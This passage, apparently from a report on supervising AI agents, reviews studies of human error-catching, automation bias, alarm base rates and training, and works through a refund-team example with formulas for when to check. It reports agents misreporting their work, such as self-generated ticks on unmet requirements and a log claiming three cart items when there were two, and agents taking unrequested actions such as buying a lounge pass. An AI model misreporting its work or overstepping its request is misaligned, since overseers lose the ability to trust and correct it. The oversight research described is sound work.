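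This result is striking, but it rests on very little data. The 11 cases came from six people, and two more catches among them would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. Different tasks also fell in different positions, although the gap in catch rates remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. Their figures also disagree by one case, because 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure is 14, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%. They call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

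The idea fits what people say about their own habits. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One recalled that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". Another said they had checked a system at first, then stopped once it was clearly "doing a good job". On a refund team, a bad error may sharpen everyone's attention for only a few refunds.

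### Clearer displays and closer involvement

If people miss errors because the record is unreadable, a better display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser while a person watches, corrects or approves its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

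The first study looked at how people check an agent's work using the ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser held two.

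For the second study, the researchers designed three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text explained the answer, with links to the evidence. A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family wanted no guest passes. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The specification also took the longest to use.

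The third study combined the best of these ideas in one display and compared it with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged completed answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

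The new display improved accuracy by two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that, with either display, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and accepted the other 11. The gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers, so on this evidence the new display did not help people detect errors.

The gain in speed is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, includes no effect. The rise in misplaced confidence is somewhat better supported, but the lower end of its interval is barely above zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement caused this rise. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. In the shop, a tick beside "amount checked against policy" would be useful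 only if something other than the agent had done the checking.

Involving people earlier doesn't solve the problem either. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a repair. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or change each action as it ran, some could do both, and the rest only received the result. Three of the six plans were faulty from the start.

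Taking part in the agent's work helped people fix faulty plans and correct mistakes in carrying them out, so the tasks went better. But it didn't make their trust more accurate, which the researchers measured by whether participants trusted flawless plans and results and distrusted flawed ones. Taking part also demanded a lot of mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse.

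The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and current agents make fewer and different mistakes. The findings about people are less likely to be out of date. The new display in the previous study made people more confident, while involvement in this study made them less confident, but neither helped them tell good work from bad. He et al. think a likely reason is that the plans sounded plausible even when they were wrong.

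### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people catch errors when they have plenty of time and a search engine, using answers from chat models, not agents. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The questions had two possible answers and covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Almost none of the participants knew these fields. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on three questions in four.

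In the first study, 192 people guessed an answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Their final answers were correct 71% of the time, compared with 75% if they had copied the model's direct answer every time. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half did better than the other half on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

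The second study gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, showed them the model's answers, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online, or about 16 hours per person. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by the model. The two groups got 73% and 74% of the questions right, no better than if they had copied the model's answers.

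Looking things up made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them can end up believing the conclusion. The effect persisted in the later part of the study, when participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They did move less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value.

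Ten other people worked without AI and averaged 73%, the same as those who had help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that seeing the answer first may hold back the best checkers and protect the weakest. A refund supervisor could try working out the amount of a large claim before she looks at the agent's figure.

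### Divided attention and automation bias

Researchers on older automation have two main explanations for such misses, complacency and bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a supervisor who answers the phone while an agent works through its queue has less attention for her other tasks, and the agent is the easiest to neglect because it rarely reports problems.

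When a decision aid is imperfect, automation bias leads people to make omission errors, where they miss a problem the aid didn't flag, and commission errors, where they follow the aid when it is wrong. The programmer who stops because the checks have passed makes an omission error, and the person who believed the log about the three items in the cart made a commission error. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

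People will probably divide their attention even more with agents than with a control panel, because agents are meant to free up their time. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Catching up afterwards is hard because the record is long and the agent has already made its choice.

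But divided attention can't be the whole explanation, because the 36 programmers had only one task and still missed most of the defects.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They wrote that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The programmers' improvement in the second round may still be compatible with this, because they had just seen their own results, had nothing else to attend to and needed to stay alert for only three more tasks. Even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the silent defects, which fits the review's claim about experts.

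### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The systems in all the experiments above made frequent errors. The coding agent's first attempt was faulty in four of six tasks, half of the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, and the chat models failed on a quarter of the questions. An agent good enough for a shop to keep using might get only one refund in fifty wrong. None of these studies varied how often the system failed, so they can't show whether people are worse at catching errors when errors are rare, though there are good reasons to expect that they are.

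One reason people miss errors is that they don't expect them. A person who has approved forty correct refunds in a row has little reason to think the next one will be wrong. Consistent with this, a single correct task seemed to undo the effect of a visible failure. Another reason is lack of practice, because someone who encounters an error once a week has few chances to learn what errors look like.

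A third reason is that missed errors make the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose the supervisor reads 125 refunds a week and 2% are wrong, which makes two or three errors. If she catches 39% of them, as the programmers did, she finds about one a week. She takes the errors she misses for correct refunds, so she thinks the agent is wrong less than 1% of the time, although the true rate is more than twice that. If she then checks less because the agent seems so reliable, she will find even fewer errors, and the agent will seem more reliable still. Only information from outside her own checking, such as customer complaints or a second person's review, can break this cycle.

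Published detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because participants knew they were in a study and most could guess that something would be wrong. But nothing depended on the outcome for them. One programmer said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that he or she would check more if the work were serious. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### A reasonable process is weak evidence

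When participants in the second Magentic-UI study accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". They made this mistake most often with the flowchart, a summary that showed little besides the process.

But an agent's plan, like its explanations, can read well even when the work is wrong. The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it appears with good work than with bad.

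Suppose 10% of an agent's refunds are wrong, and the agent writes a sensible plan for 95% of the correct refunds and 90% of the wrong ones. A supervisor who reads a sensible plan should lower her estimate of the chance that the refund is wrong only from 10% to 9.5%. Suppose she instead compares the amount with the order record, which catches 80% of wrong refunds and never flags a correct one. If the refund passes this check, the chance that it is wrong falls from 10% to about 2%. She learns much more from the comparison, although reading the plan may well take longer and feel more like supervision.

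Some participants found errors in the plan, for instance when the agent had left out one of the conditions in the question, and many felt lost when a summary gave them results without the steps. A bad plan is strong evidence that something is wrong, but many people seem to treat a good plan as equally informative, though it shows very little.

### Is it wrong to check a reliable system less?

Moray and Inagaki, who studied how people work with machines, raised a serious objection to research on complacency that applies to much of the above. Checking takes time away from other work, and the more reliable a system is, the less each check will find. Someone who rarely checks a good system may be using her time sensibly, and it is unfair to call her complacent in hindsight when an error slips through.

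The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues partly support the idea that people choose how closely to check an agent's work. People described checking important work closely and letting trivial work through, and some did so knowingly. Several valued the time this saved, which is reasonable when the task is as minor as a £4 refund.

It is better to judge a person's checking against the best that anyone could achieve in the same time than to count every missed error as a failure. Suppose an agent settles 200 refunds a day and the supervisor has time to check 40. Fifty of the refunds involve special offers, and 10% of those are wrong. The other 150 are ordinary, and 1% of those are wrong. The agent therefore makes an average of 6.5 errors a day.

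| How she spends her 40 checks | Errors she can expect to reach |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all refunds | 1.3 |
| All on special offers | 4 |

Even if the reviewer spots every error in the cases she checks, she can't catch more than four of the day's 6.5 errors, so a target of catching them all is unrealistic. If she finds three, she has missed more than half of the day's errors but caught three-quarters of those she could have found. If she spreads her checks evenly, she will catch only about a third of those she could have found, however hard she works. She should still keep a few checks for ordinary refunds, because otherwise she won't notice when an update moves the errors.

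This comparison separates two kinds of missed error that a simple count combines. A supervisor may not look at the refund that contains the error, or she may look at it and see nothing wrong. The objection excuses the first kind but does much less to excuse the second. Most of the programmers' misses were of the second kind. They usually did check further, and then handed over defective code with high confidence. If they had knowingly saved effort, they would have been less sure of the result.

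Nobody has measured how many of an agent's errors a supervisor could catch at best. For the coding tasks, a fair standard would be the share of defects that a skilled programmer finds with the same tools and time, rather than 100%. Beginners found 17% of the defects, but their misses should not all be attributed to complacency. Even the advanced participants found only 57%, and many beginners may not have known enough Python to see the problem.

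## When is it worth stepping in?

A supervisor who has time to check 40 of the day's 200 refunds must choose which ones. A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost, including the harm from overturning a correct refund. On rough figures for the shop, a possible £5,000 error is worth checking for, but a possible £50 error isn't, though a single warning sign can make the smaller one worth checking for too. Even a high risk of error doesn't justify stepping in when doing so can't improve the outcome.

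### A rule for a single check

The supervisor should check an action when

**p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W**

- **p** is the chance that the action is faulty.
- **d** is the chance that the check catches the fault.
- **L** is the loss if the faulty action goes through.
- **c** is the cost of the check, mostly her time.
- **f** is the chance that she wrongly overturns a sound action.
- **W** is the cost of doing so.

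The left side is the average saving from a check, which saves L only if the action is faulty and she catches the fault. The right side is the loss from checking. She loses c every time, and when the action is sound (probability 1 − p), she sometimes overturns it.

Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, and she catches 60% of the wrong ones she checks. Each check costs £2 of her time. She also overturns 5% of the correct refunds she checks, and each of these mistakes costs £10 in apologies and rework.

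- Cost of a check: £2 + 0.98 × 0.05 × £10 = £2.49
- Average saving: 0.02 × 0.60 × L = 0.012 × L
- Break-even loss: £2.49 ÷ 0.012 = £207.50, or about £208

Checking for a £50 error saves 60p on average and costs £2.49. Checking for a £5,000 error saves £60 at the same cost.

The 60% detection rate may be too high. The programmers detected 39% of silent defects, and at that rate the break-even loss rises to £319. Less effective checks are worth making less often, though a manager may respond to poor detection by ordering more of them.

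L is the loss from the error, which may be much smaller than the refund. If the agent pays £300 when it should have paid £280, the shop loses £20. L can also be much larger than one refund. An agent that misreads the shop's date format may repeat the mistake in thirty refunds of £20, so catching it early could save nearly £600.

### What a warning sign changes

Suppose a warning sign, such as an ambiguous date, is ten times as common in wrong refunds as in correct ones. Without the sign, the odds that a refund is wrong are 2 to 98. With it, they are 20 to 98, so p rises from 2% to 20 ÷ 118, or about 17%. The break-even loss falls from £208 to £24. Checking for a £50 error now saves about £5.08 and costs £2.42, so it is worth doing.

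The absence of a sign is informative too. If the sign appears in half of the wrong refunds and 5% of the correct ones, a refund without it has a 1.1% chance of being wrong, and the break-even loss rises to about £391. Looking for the sign is worthwhile only if it takes little effort, so software should do it where possible.

### Why people ignore alarms

An alarm is a warning sign that software looks for. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and an alarm goes off for 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The numbers for 10,000 refunds are as follows.

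| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct refunds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. If the supervisor catches 60% of the faults she looks at, she finds something wrong after only 54 alarms, about one in eleven, so the alarm seems even less reliable to her than it is. She may well decide that it is broken and stop responding to it.

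An alarm is worth checking unless the amount is small, even though it is probably false. With a 15% chance of error, checking pays if the error would cost more than about £26, so an alarm on a £50 refund is worth checking. Without an alarm, the chance of an error is about 0.1%, and checking pays only if the error would cost more than about £3,900.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents, built by Wang and colleagues, that runs at this rate. But coding agents often fail at hard tasks, and if 30% of runs fail, the alarm in the table would be right 89% of the times it goes off. A vendor can therefore honestly demonstrate an accurate alarm on difficult work, and the shop can still find that most of its alarms are false because only 1% of its refunds are wrong. For half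 of the shop's alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%.

A monitor may also score well in tests just by recognizing hard tasks, without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. For example, an alarm that goes off for every special offer adds nothing if the team already knows that special offers are risky. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes testing for this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task.

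### Why a high risk is not enough

The rule so far assumes that catching a fault prevents the whole loss, which isn't always true. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that a monitor gives the same risk score, 0.82. Handing the first to a stronger helper would rescue it, but the second will fail whoever takes over, so it is best to quit. A rule based only on the risk score has to treat both runs alike.

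The refund team could face the same problem with two £300 refunds that are equally likely to be wrong. One involves a special offer, and the supervisor can settle it by reading the offer's terms. The other depends on whether a kettle was cracked on arrival, which neither she nor the agent can find out, so checking that refund would take just as much effort and change nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea mainly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They replayed an agent's run up to a certain point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert and quitting, each from that same point. This gave them the outcome of all three options, whereas ordinary logs record only the outcome of the option taken. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%.

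They then trained otherwise identical monitors on different targets. Changing the target from failure to the value of handing over reduced the average shortfall from the best available option from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where quitting is worth zero. Improving a score's calibration did not have this effect. One correction cut a confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the decisions as poor as before, because it did not change how the runs ranked against each other.

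In a live test on 300 new tasks, the helper was another language model, GPT-5.4.

| When the agent handed over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When failure looked likely | 48% | 37% |
| When a controller trained on the results of each option chose it | 35% | 45% |
| Every time | 100% | 40% |

The controller also had more information than the risk score and could quit as well as hand over, so the live test doesn't show how much each difference contributed. On the study's combined measure of success and cost, it did only slightly better than quitting every task at the start. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions. None of the helpers were people. But a supervisor needs to know what stepping in would change, and this logical point doesn't depend on these results.

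Stepping in can also spoil work that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a software critic that accurately predicted when agents would fail. When the critic expected a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. One agent's success rate at answering questions was 64% without the critic and at most 38.5% with it.

If a share p of runs would fail without the critic, and the critic rescues a share r of those but disrupts a share q of the successful ones, it helps only when p × r > (1 − p) × q, or p > q ÷ (r + q). This is the refund rule when checking is free and both kinds of mistake cost the same. In a pilot of 50 household tasks, the critic rescued about 12% of failing runs and disrupted about 56% of successful ones, so it could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the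 time, and in the full test the critic helped slightly, raising success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

A person who knows the work probably disrupts less than this critic did. Even so, a shop could run a similar pilot. The agent would handle the same past cases with and without intervention, and the shop would count rescues and disruptions separately.

When stepping in can still prevent only a share s of the loss, the left side of the refund rule becomes p × d × s × L. For example, if the money has already reached the customer and the shop recovers a tenth of such payments, the break-even loss is ten times higher, at about £2,075.

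### Approving, watching and auditing

Approval beforehand, live monitoring and sampled audits differ in how much of a loss they can still prevent.

| Method | What it can prevent | What it costs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | The whole loss | A check and a delay for every held action | Large losses and actions nobody can undo |
| Live monitoring | Whatever has not yet happened when she notices | Attention throughout the run | Long runs where an early mistake spoils later steps |
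| Sampled audit | Repeats of the same error | A fixed number of checks | Frequent, small or reversible actions |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. It also recommends using drafts, trial runs and recycle bins so that fewer steps are irreversible. If the shop holds every payment for an hour before it leaves the bank, an error found within that hour costs almost nothing.

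Approval works better when the supervisor can do more than accept or reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service for building agents that can either ask for a simple confirmation or hand an action back to a person, who can change its details or add information. For example, a supervisor could correct a £140 refund to £120 instead of rejecting it and starting again.

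Live monitoring is demanding, and many people don't do it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 40.2% of survey respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. Interviewees watched more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Only some of these factors belong in the rule for when to step in. Greater trust, for example, justifies less checking only if the agent has become more reliable.

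An audit usually happens too late to correct the refund it examines, but it can reveal an error that the agent keeps making. Suppose an update causes a new error in 5% of ordinary refunds, and the team audits ten at random each day. If the team has a 60% chance of spotting the error in each faulty refund it audits, it has a 26% chance of finding the problem on the first day and a 78% chance within five working days. The sample has to be random so that it also covers the refunds staff consider safe.

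The law limits the choice for some systems. According to a legal talk reported by Langer and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen during use by someone who can stop the system or override its output. An audit alone would not meet that requirement. A refund agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act.

### When to interrupt the work

In long tasks, the timing of a check matters because later steps build on earlier ones. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents. After finding a wrong result, they usually went back through the steps from the beginning, located the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited for it to redo the rest. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimize the total time this process is likely to take.

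A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes t seconds, each step has a chance e of going wrong, and redoing a step takes r seconds. If the supervisor checks every k steps, an error wastes about half of that stretch. The time lost per step is then roughly

t ÷ k + e × r × k ÷ 2

and it is lowest when k = √(2t ÷ (e × r)). With a 20-second check, 10 seconds to redo a step and a 2% error rate, the best interval is about 14 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it is about 28. An agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes therefore needs half as many checks.

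Zhou and colleagues tested their own model with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Compared with checking only at the end, checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). They cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Most participants (81%) preferred having checkpoints. These agents were expected to finish only about a third of tasks without an error, so a shop with a more reliable agent would gain less. The model is also based only on time, so an irreversible step needs a check beforehand, even if the model would place the checkpoint elsewhere.

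Waiting for an agent has drawbacks too. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents every day at a large technology company for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, but this frequently felt like wasted time. One caught an agent looking in the wrong folder. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and some became so absorbed that they stayed away longer than intended.

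The cost of a check should therefore include the time the supervisor takes to return to what she was doing. At £20 an hour, a six-minute check costs £2. If she spends two of those minutes reading the refund and four finding her place again, handling five refunds in one sitting cuts the cost per check to 93p and the break-even loss from £208 to about £119. Customers wait a little longer, so the team might review held refunds at fixed times and let only urgent alarms interrupt her.

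### Can an agent predict when people will step in?

If an agent knew when its supervisor was likely to step in, it could ask at those moments and otherwise carry on. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 400 runs in which 20 people worked with a web-browsing agent. The participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to enforce preferences they hadn't stated and to help with pages the agent couldn't operate. One participant didn't realize that the brand of toothpaste mattered until the agent was about to buy the wrong one.

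People also had different habits. Some rarely stepped in. Others took over late and finished the task themselves, alternated with the agent throughout, or made brief corrections and handed control back. A team that judges its supervisors by counting interventions may therefore be measuring these habits.

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict at each step whether the person would intervene. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps. Always predicting "no" would have scored exactly the same, because people intervened on only about 15% of steps. The best model's F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most interventions and raises few false alarms, was 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.26 for always predicting "yes".

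The researchers nevertheless built the predictions into an agent that asked for help only at the chosen moments. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the version without predictions. Twelve of the 16 had never used the older version, so the comparison is largely between different people.

Even a perfect prediction of when people step in may not show when they should. Someone who doesn't notice a silent defect won't intervene, so an agent trained on her behaviour would learn not to ask in such cases.

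### Written criteria for the refund team

Staff who write their own rules may not write useful ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

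Some participants decided whether to approve each action, and others decided only on the ones a model referred to them. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, while those who set rules blocked 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about.

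The study was a short simulation with no real money at stake, and some of the rule-writers were not randomly assigned. But it shows a weakness in the "ask me first" rule, which postpones the decision without giving the supervisor any basis for making it. The categories were also broad, since "spend money" covered both the lounge pass and the airport ride the user wanted.

A useful criterion therefore states the kind of refund, the amount at stake and what would make the supervisor refuse. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of ordinary refunds and 10% of those with special offers are wrong. If the other figures stay the same, the rule gives these limits.

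| Kind of refund | Chance it is wrong | Check if an error could cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | £416 |
| Ordinary, with a warning sign | 9% | £45 |
| Special offer | 10% | £41 |
| Special offer, with a warning sign | 53% | £7 |

The shop's single £100 limit is too strict for ordinary refunds and too loose for special offers. The team might round the figures and write the following.

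- **Let through:** Ordinary refunds of up to £100 with no warning sign go out unchecked, apart from the daily audit. The limit can rise towards £400 once audits confirm the 1% error rate.
- **Check before payment:** Hold larger ordinary refunds, and hold any refund over £40 that involves a special offer or a warning sign. If both apply, hold it whatever the amount.
- **Correct or refuse:** Work out the amount from the order record before looking at the agent's figure. If they differ by more than £1, correct the refund. If the record can't settle the question, ask the customer for evidence instead of rereading the agent's log.
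- **Pause the agent:** Do this when two refunds in a day show the same error, or when the log shows a tool or file the task doesn't call for.
- **Block in the software:** The agent can't delete records or repay more than the customer paid.
- **Audit:** Check ten random refunds a day from those let through.

The audit breaks the rule for single checks, because checking a single £20 refund is never worth the £2.49 it costs. The audit is done to find repeated errors and keep the figures in the table up to date.

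### What if nobody knows the numbers?

A team will rarely know any of these quantities precisely, but it can test whether a plausible mistake in its estimates would change the decision. This table shows how changing one estimate at a time affects the £208 break-even loss.

| Estimate | If it is half as large | If it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault (2%) | £416 | £103 |
| Chance of catching it (60%) | £415 | £138 (at 90%) |
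| Cost of a check (£2) | £124 | £374 |
| Chance of wrongly overturning (5%) | £187 | £248 |
| Cost of wrongly overturning (£10) | £187 | £248 |

None of these changes makes a £50 error worth checking for or a £5,000 error not worth it. If all five estimates are off in the same direction at once, the break-even loss could be as low as £31 or as high as about £1,990. A £5,000 error would still be worth checking for, but a £50 error could be too. Any exact limit between these amounts is partly a guess, so the team shouldn't spend long arguing over whether to set it at £150 or £250.

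The order in which to check refunds is more robust than the limit. If two refunds are equally easy to check, the one with the larger p × L should usually come first, whatever her time is worth. An ordinary refund deserves a check before a special offer only if about ten times as much is at stake.

Wrongly overturning a refund matters little here only because the cost is small. If each wrongful refusal cost the shop £200, perhaps because customers left for good, the break-even loss would rise to £983. Someone supervising an agent that pays wages should estimate this cost carefully, because wrongly stopping a payment could leave an employee without rent money.

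The most useful estimate to improve is the chance of a fault. If the team checks 200 random refunds thoroughly and finds four wrong, its best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, which would put the break-even loss between about £80 and £830. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from a published figure and updating it with each success and failure. A team that starts from 2 errors in 100 and then finds 3 in the next 50 would raise its estimate to 5 in 150, or 3.3%.

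The method doesn't work for rare disasters. Suppose a deleted database would cost £1 million, and the chance that any one action deletes it is between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million. Checking each action would save anywhere from less than a penny to £6, so the team can't tell from the estimate whether a £2.49 check is worthwhile. The team can avoid the question by removing the agent's permission to delete, or by requiring approval for every deletion however reliable the agent seems.

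## How can staff be taught when to step in?

The refund team can use written criteria to decide which refunds to hold, but a supervisor still has to recognize a wrong refund when she opens it. The best-supported way to teach this is to let people practise on cases where the system fails and then show them what they missed. In experiments with older automation, people who had experienced a failure made far fewer errors than people who had only been warned about one. They improved mainly on the kind of failure they had experienced, so a course needs to cover each kind.

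It is unclear whether this also works for agents. A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no trial that trained people to supervise AI agents and then measured whether they caught more errors. More broadly, Dhanorkar and colleagues write that most research on human oversight is disconnected from practice because it either tests people on artificial checking tasks or stays conceptual.

### A warning compared with experience

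In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the cause and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed on screen for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks that competed for their attention.

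Everyone spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session, the researchers introduced the aid, warned everyone that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, it then worked perfectly throughout the training. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told these students how many faults they had detected.

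The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and stayed silent at the tenth. It also missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first silent fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second silent fault | 22% | 18% |
| Looked at system data while no alarm was on | 14 clicks a minute | 19 clicks a minute |

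The analysis covers only 23 students, and the 80% is probably eight people out of ten. Still, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one at the first silent fault. The experimenter gave feedback with the missed alarms, so the result doesn't show what students would have learned from missed alarms without feedback.

By the second silent fault, the difference between the groups had almost gone. The students who had only heard the warning had by then been through a missed alarm themselves, which seems to have taught them about as much as the training taught the others. On this reading, the advantage of training is that the first miss happens where it does no harm. A refund supervisor could learn the same lesson from a real £5,000 mistake, but if she makes it on a practice ticket, the shop loses no money.

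### Lessons that stay with one kind of failure

The missed alarms did not prepare students for the wrong diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 (74%) followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The students who caught the error had already been checking more carefully. During the nine faults that the aid handled correctly, they had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, while those who later followed the wrong advice had looked at 49%.

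An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the opposite result. People who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training has to include failures of every function the automation performs.

The refund agent similarly flags refunds it is unsure about and proposes an amount. A supervisor who practises on wrong refunds that the agent didn't flag will probably look harder at unflagged refunds, but she may still accept the amount the agent proposes for a flagged one. An agent also reads messages, chooses tools and reports on its own work, so a course on supervising it has many more functions to cover than one for the aid.

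In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested wrong diagnoses with more people, using the same kind of simulation. The 88 students had first passed a test of finding faults by hand. The researchers told them all that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and to always cross-check it. For half of them, its first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. The aid was then correct five times for some students and twenty times for others, before a final wrong diagnosis.

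| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One bad experience with the aid was followed by far fewer errors, and twenty correct diagnoses in a row didn't clearly undo the effect. Among students who worked with the aid for the full two hours, those who saw it fail early looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. The difference lasted throughout the session.

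In this simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so people found out at once that the aid had been wrong. A wrong refund gives no such sign, so a supervisor may approve fifty of them without a bad experience unless a trainer or an audit shows her the mistakes.

The researchers also asked the eleven students who followed the final wrong diagnosis what they had seen. Six had not looked at every necessary reading. The other five had, but four of them couldn't report the readings correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far below normal. So teaching a refund supervisor to open the order record may not be enough. If she has to write down the price the customer paid, she is less likely to look at the number without taking it in.

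### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results can be reconciled with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. An error can become rarer without disappearing, and two of the 44 students with an earlier failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey also worked on the 2008 experiments and on the experiment with 88 students, which appeared in the same year as the review.

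The 2008 results even support the conclusion about instructions, since most of the students who had only a warning missed the first silent fault. They also suggest why ordinary practice helps so little. The students whose aid never failed in training had practised working only with a reliable aid.

The review draws on broader evidence than the experiments, which used only engineering students, one simulation and a few hours of work. Neither experiment tested whether the effect lasts for weeks, or whether it holds when failures are as rare as they are in a well-run operation. Experts can also be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

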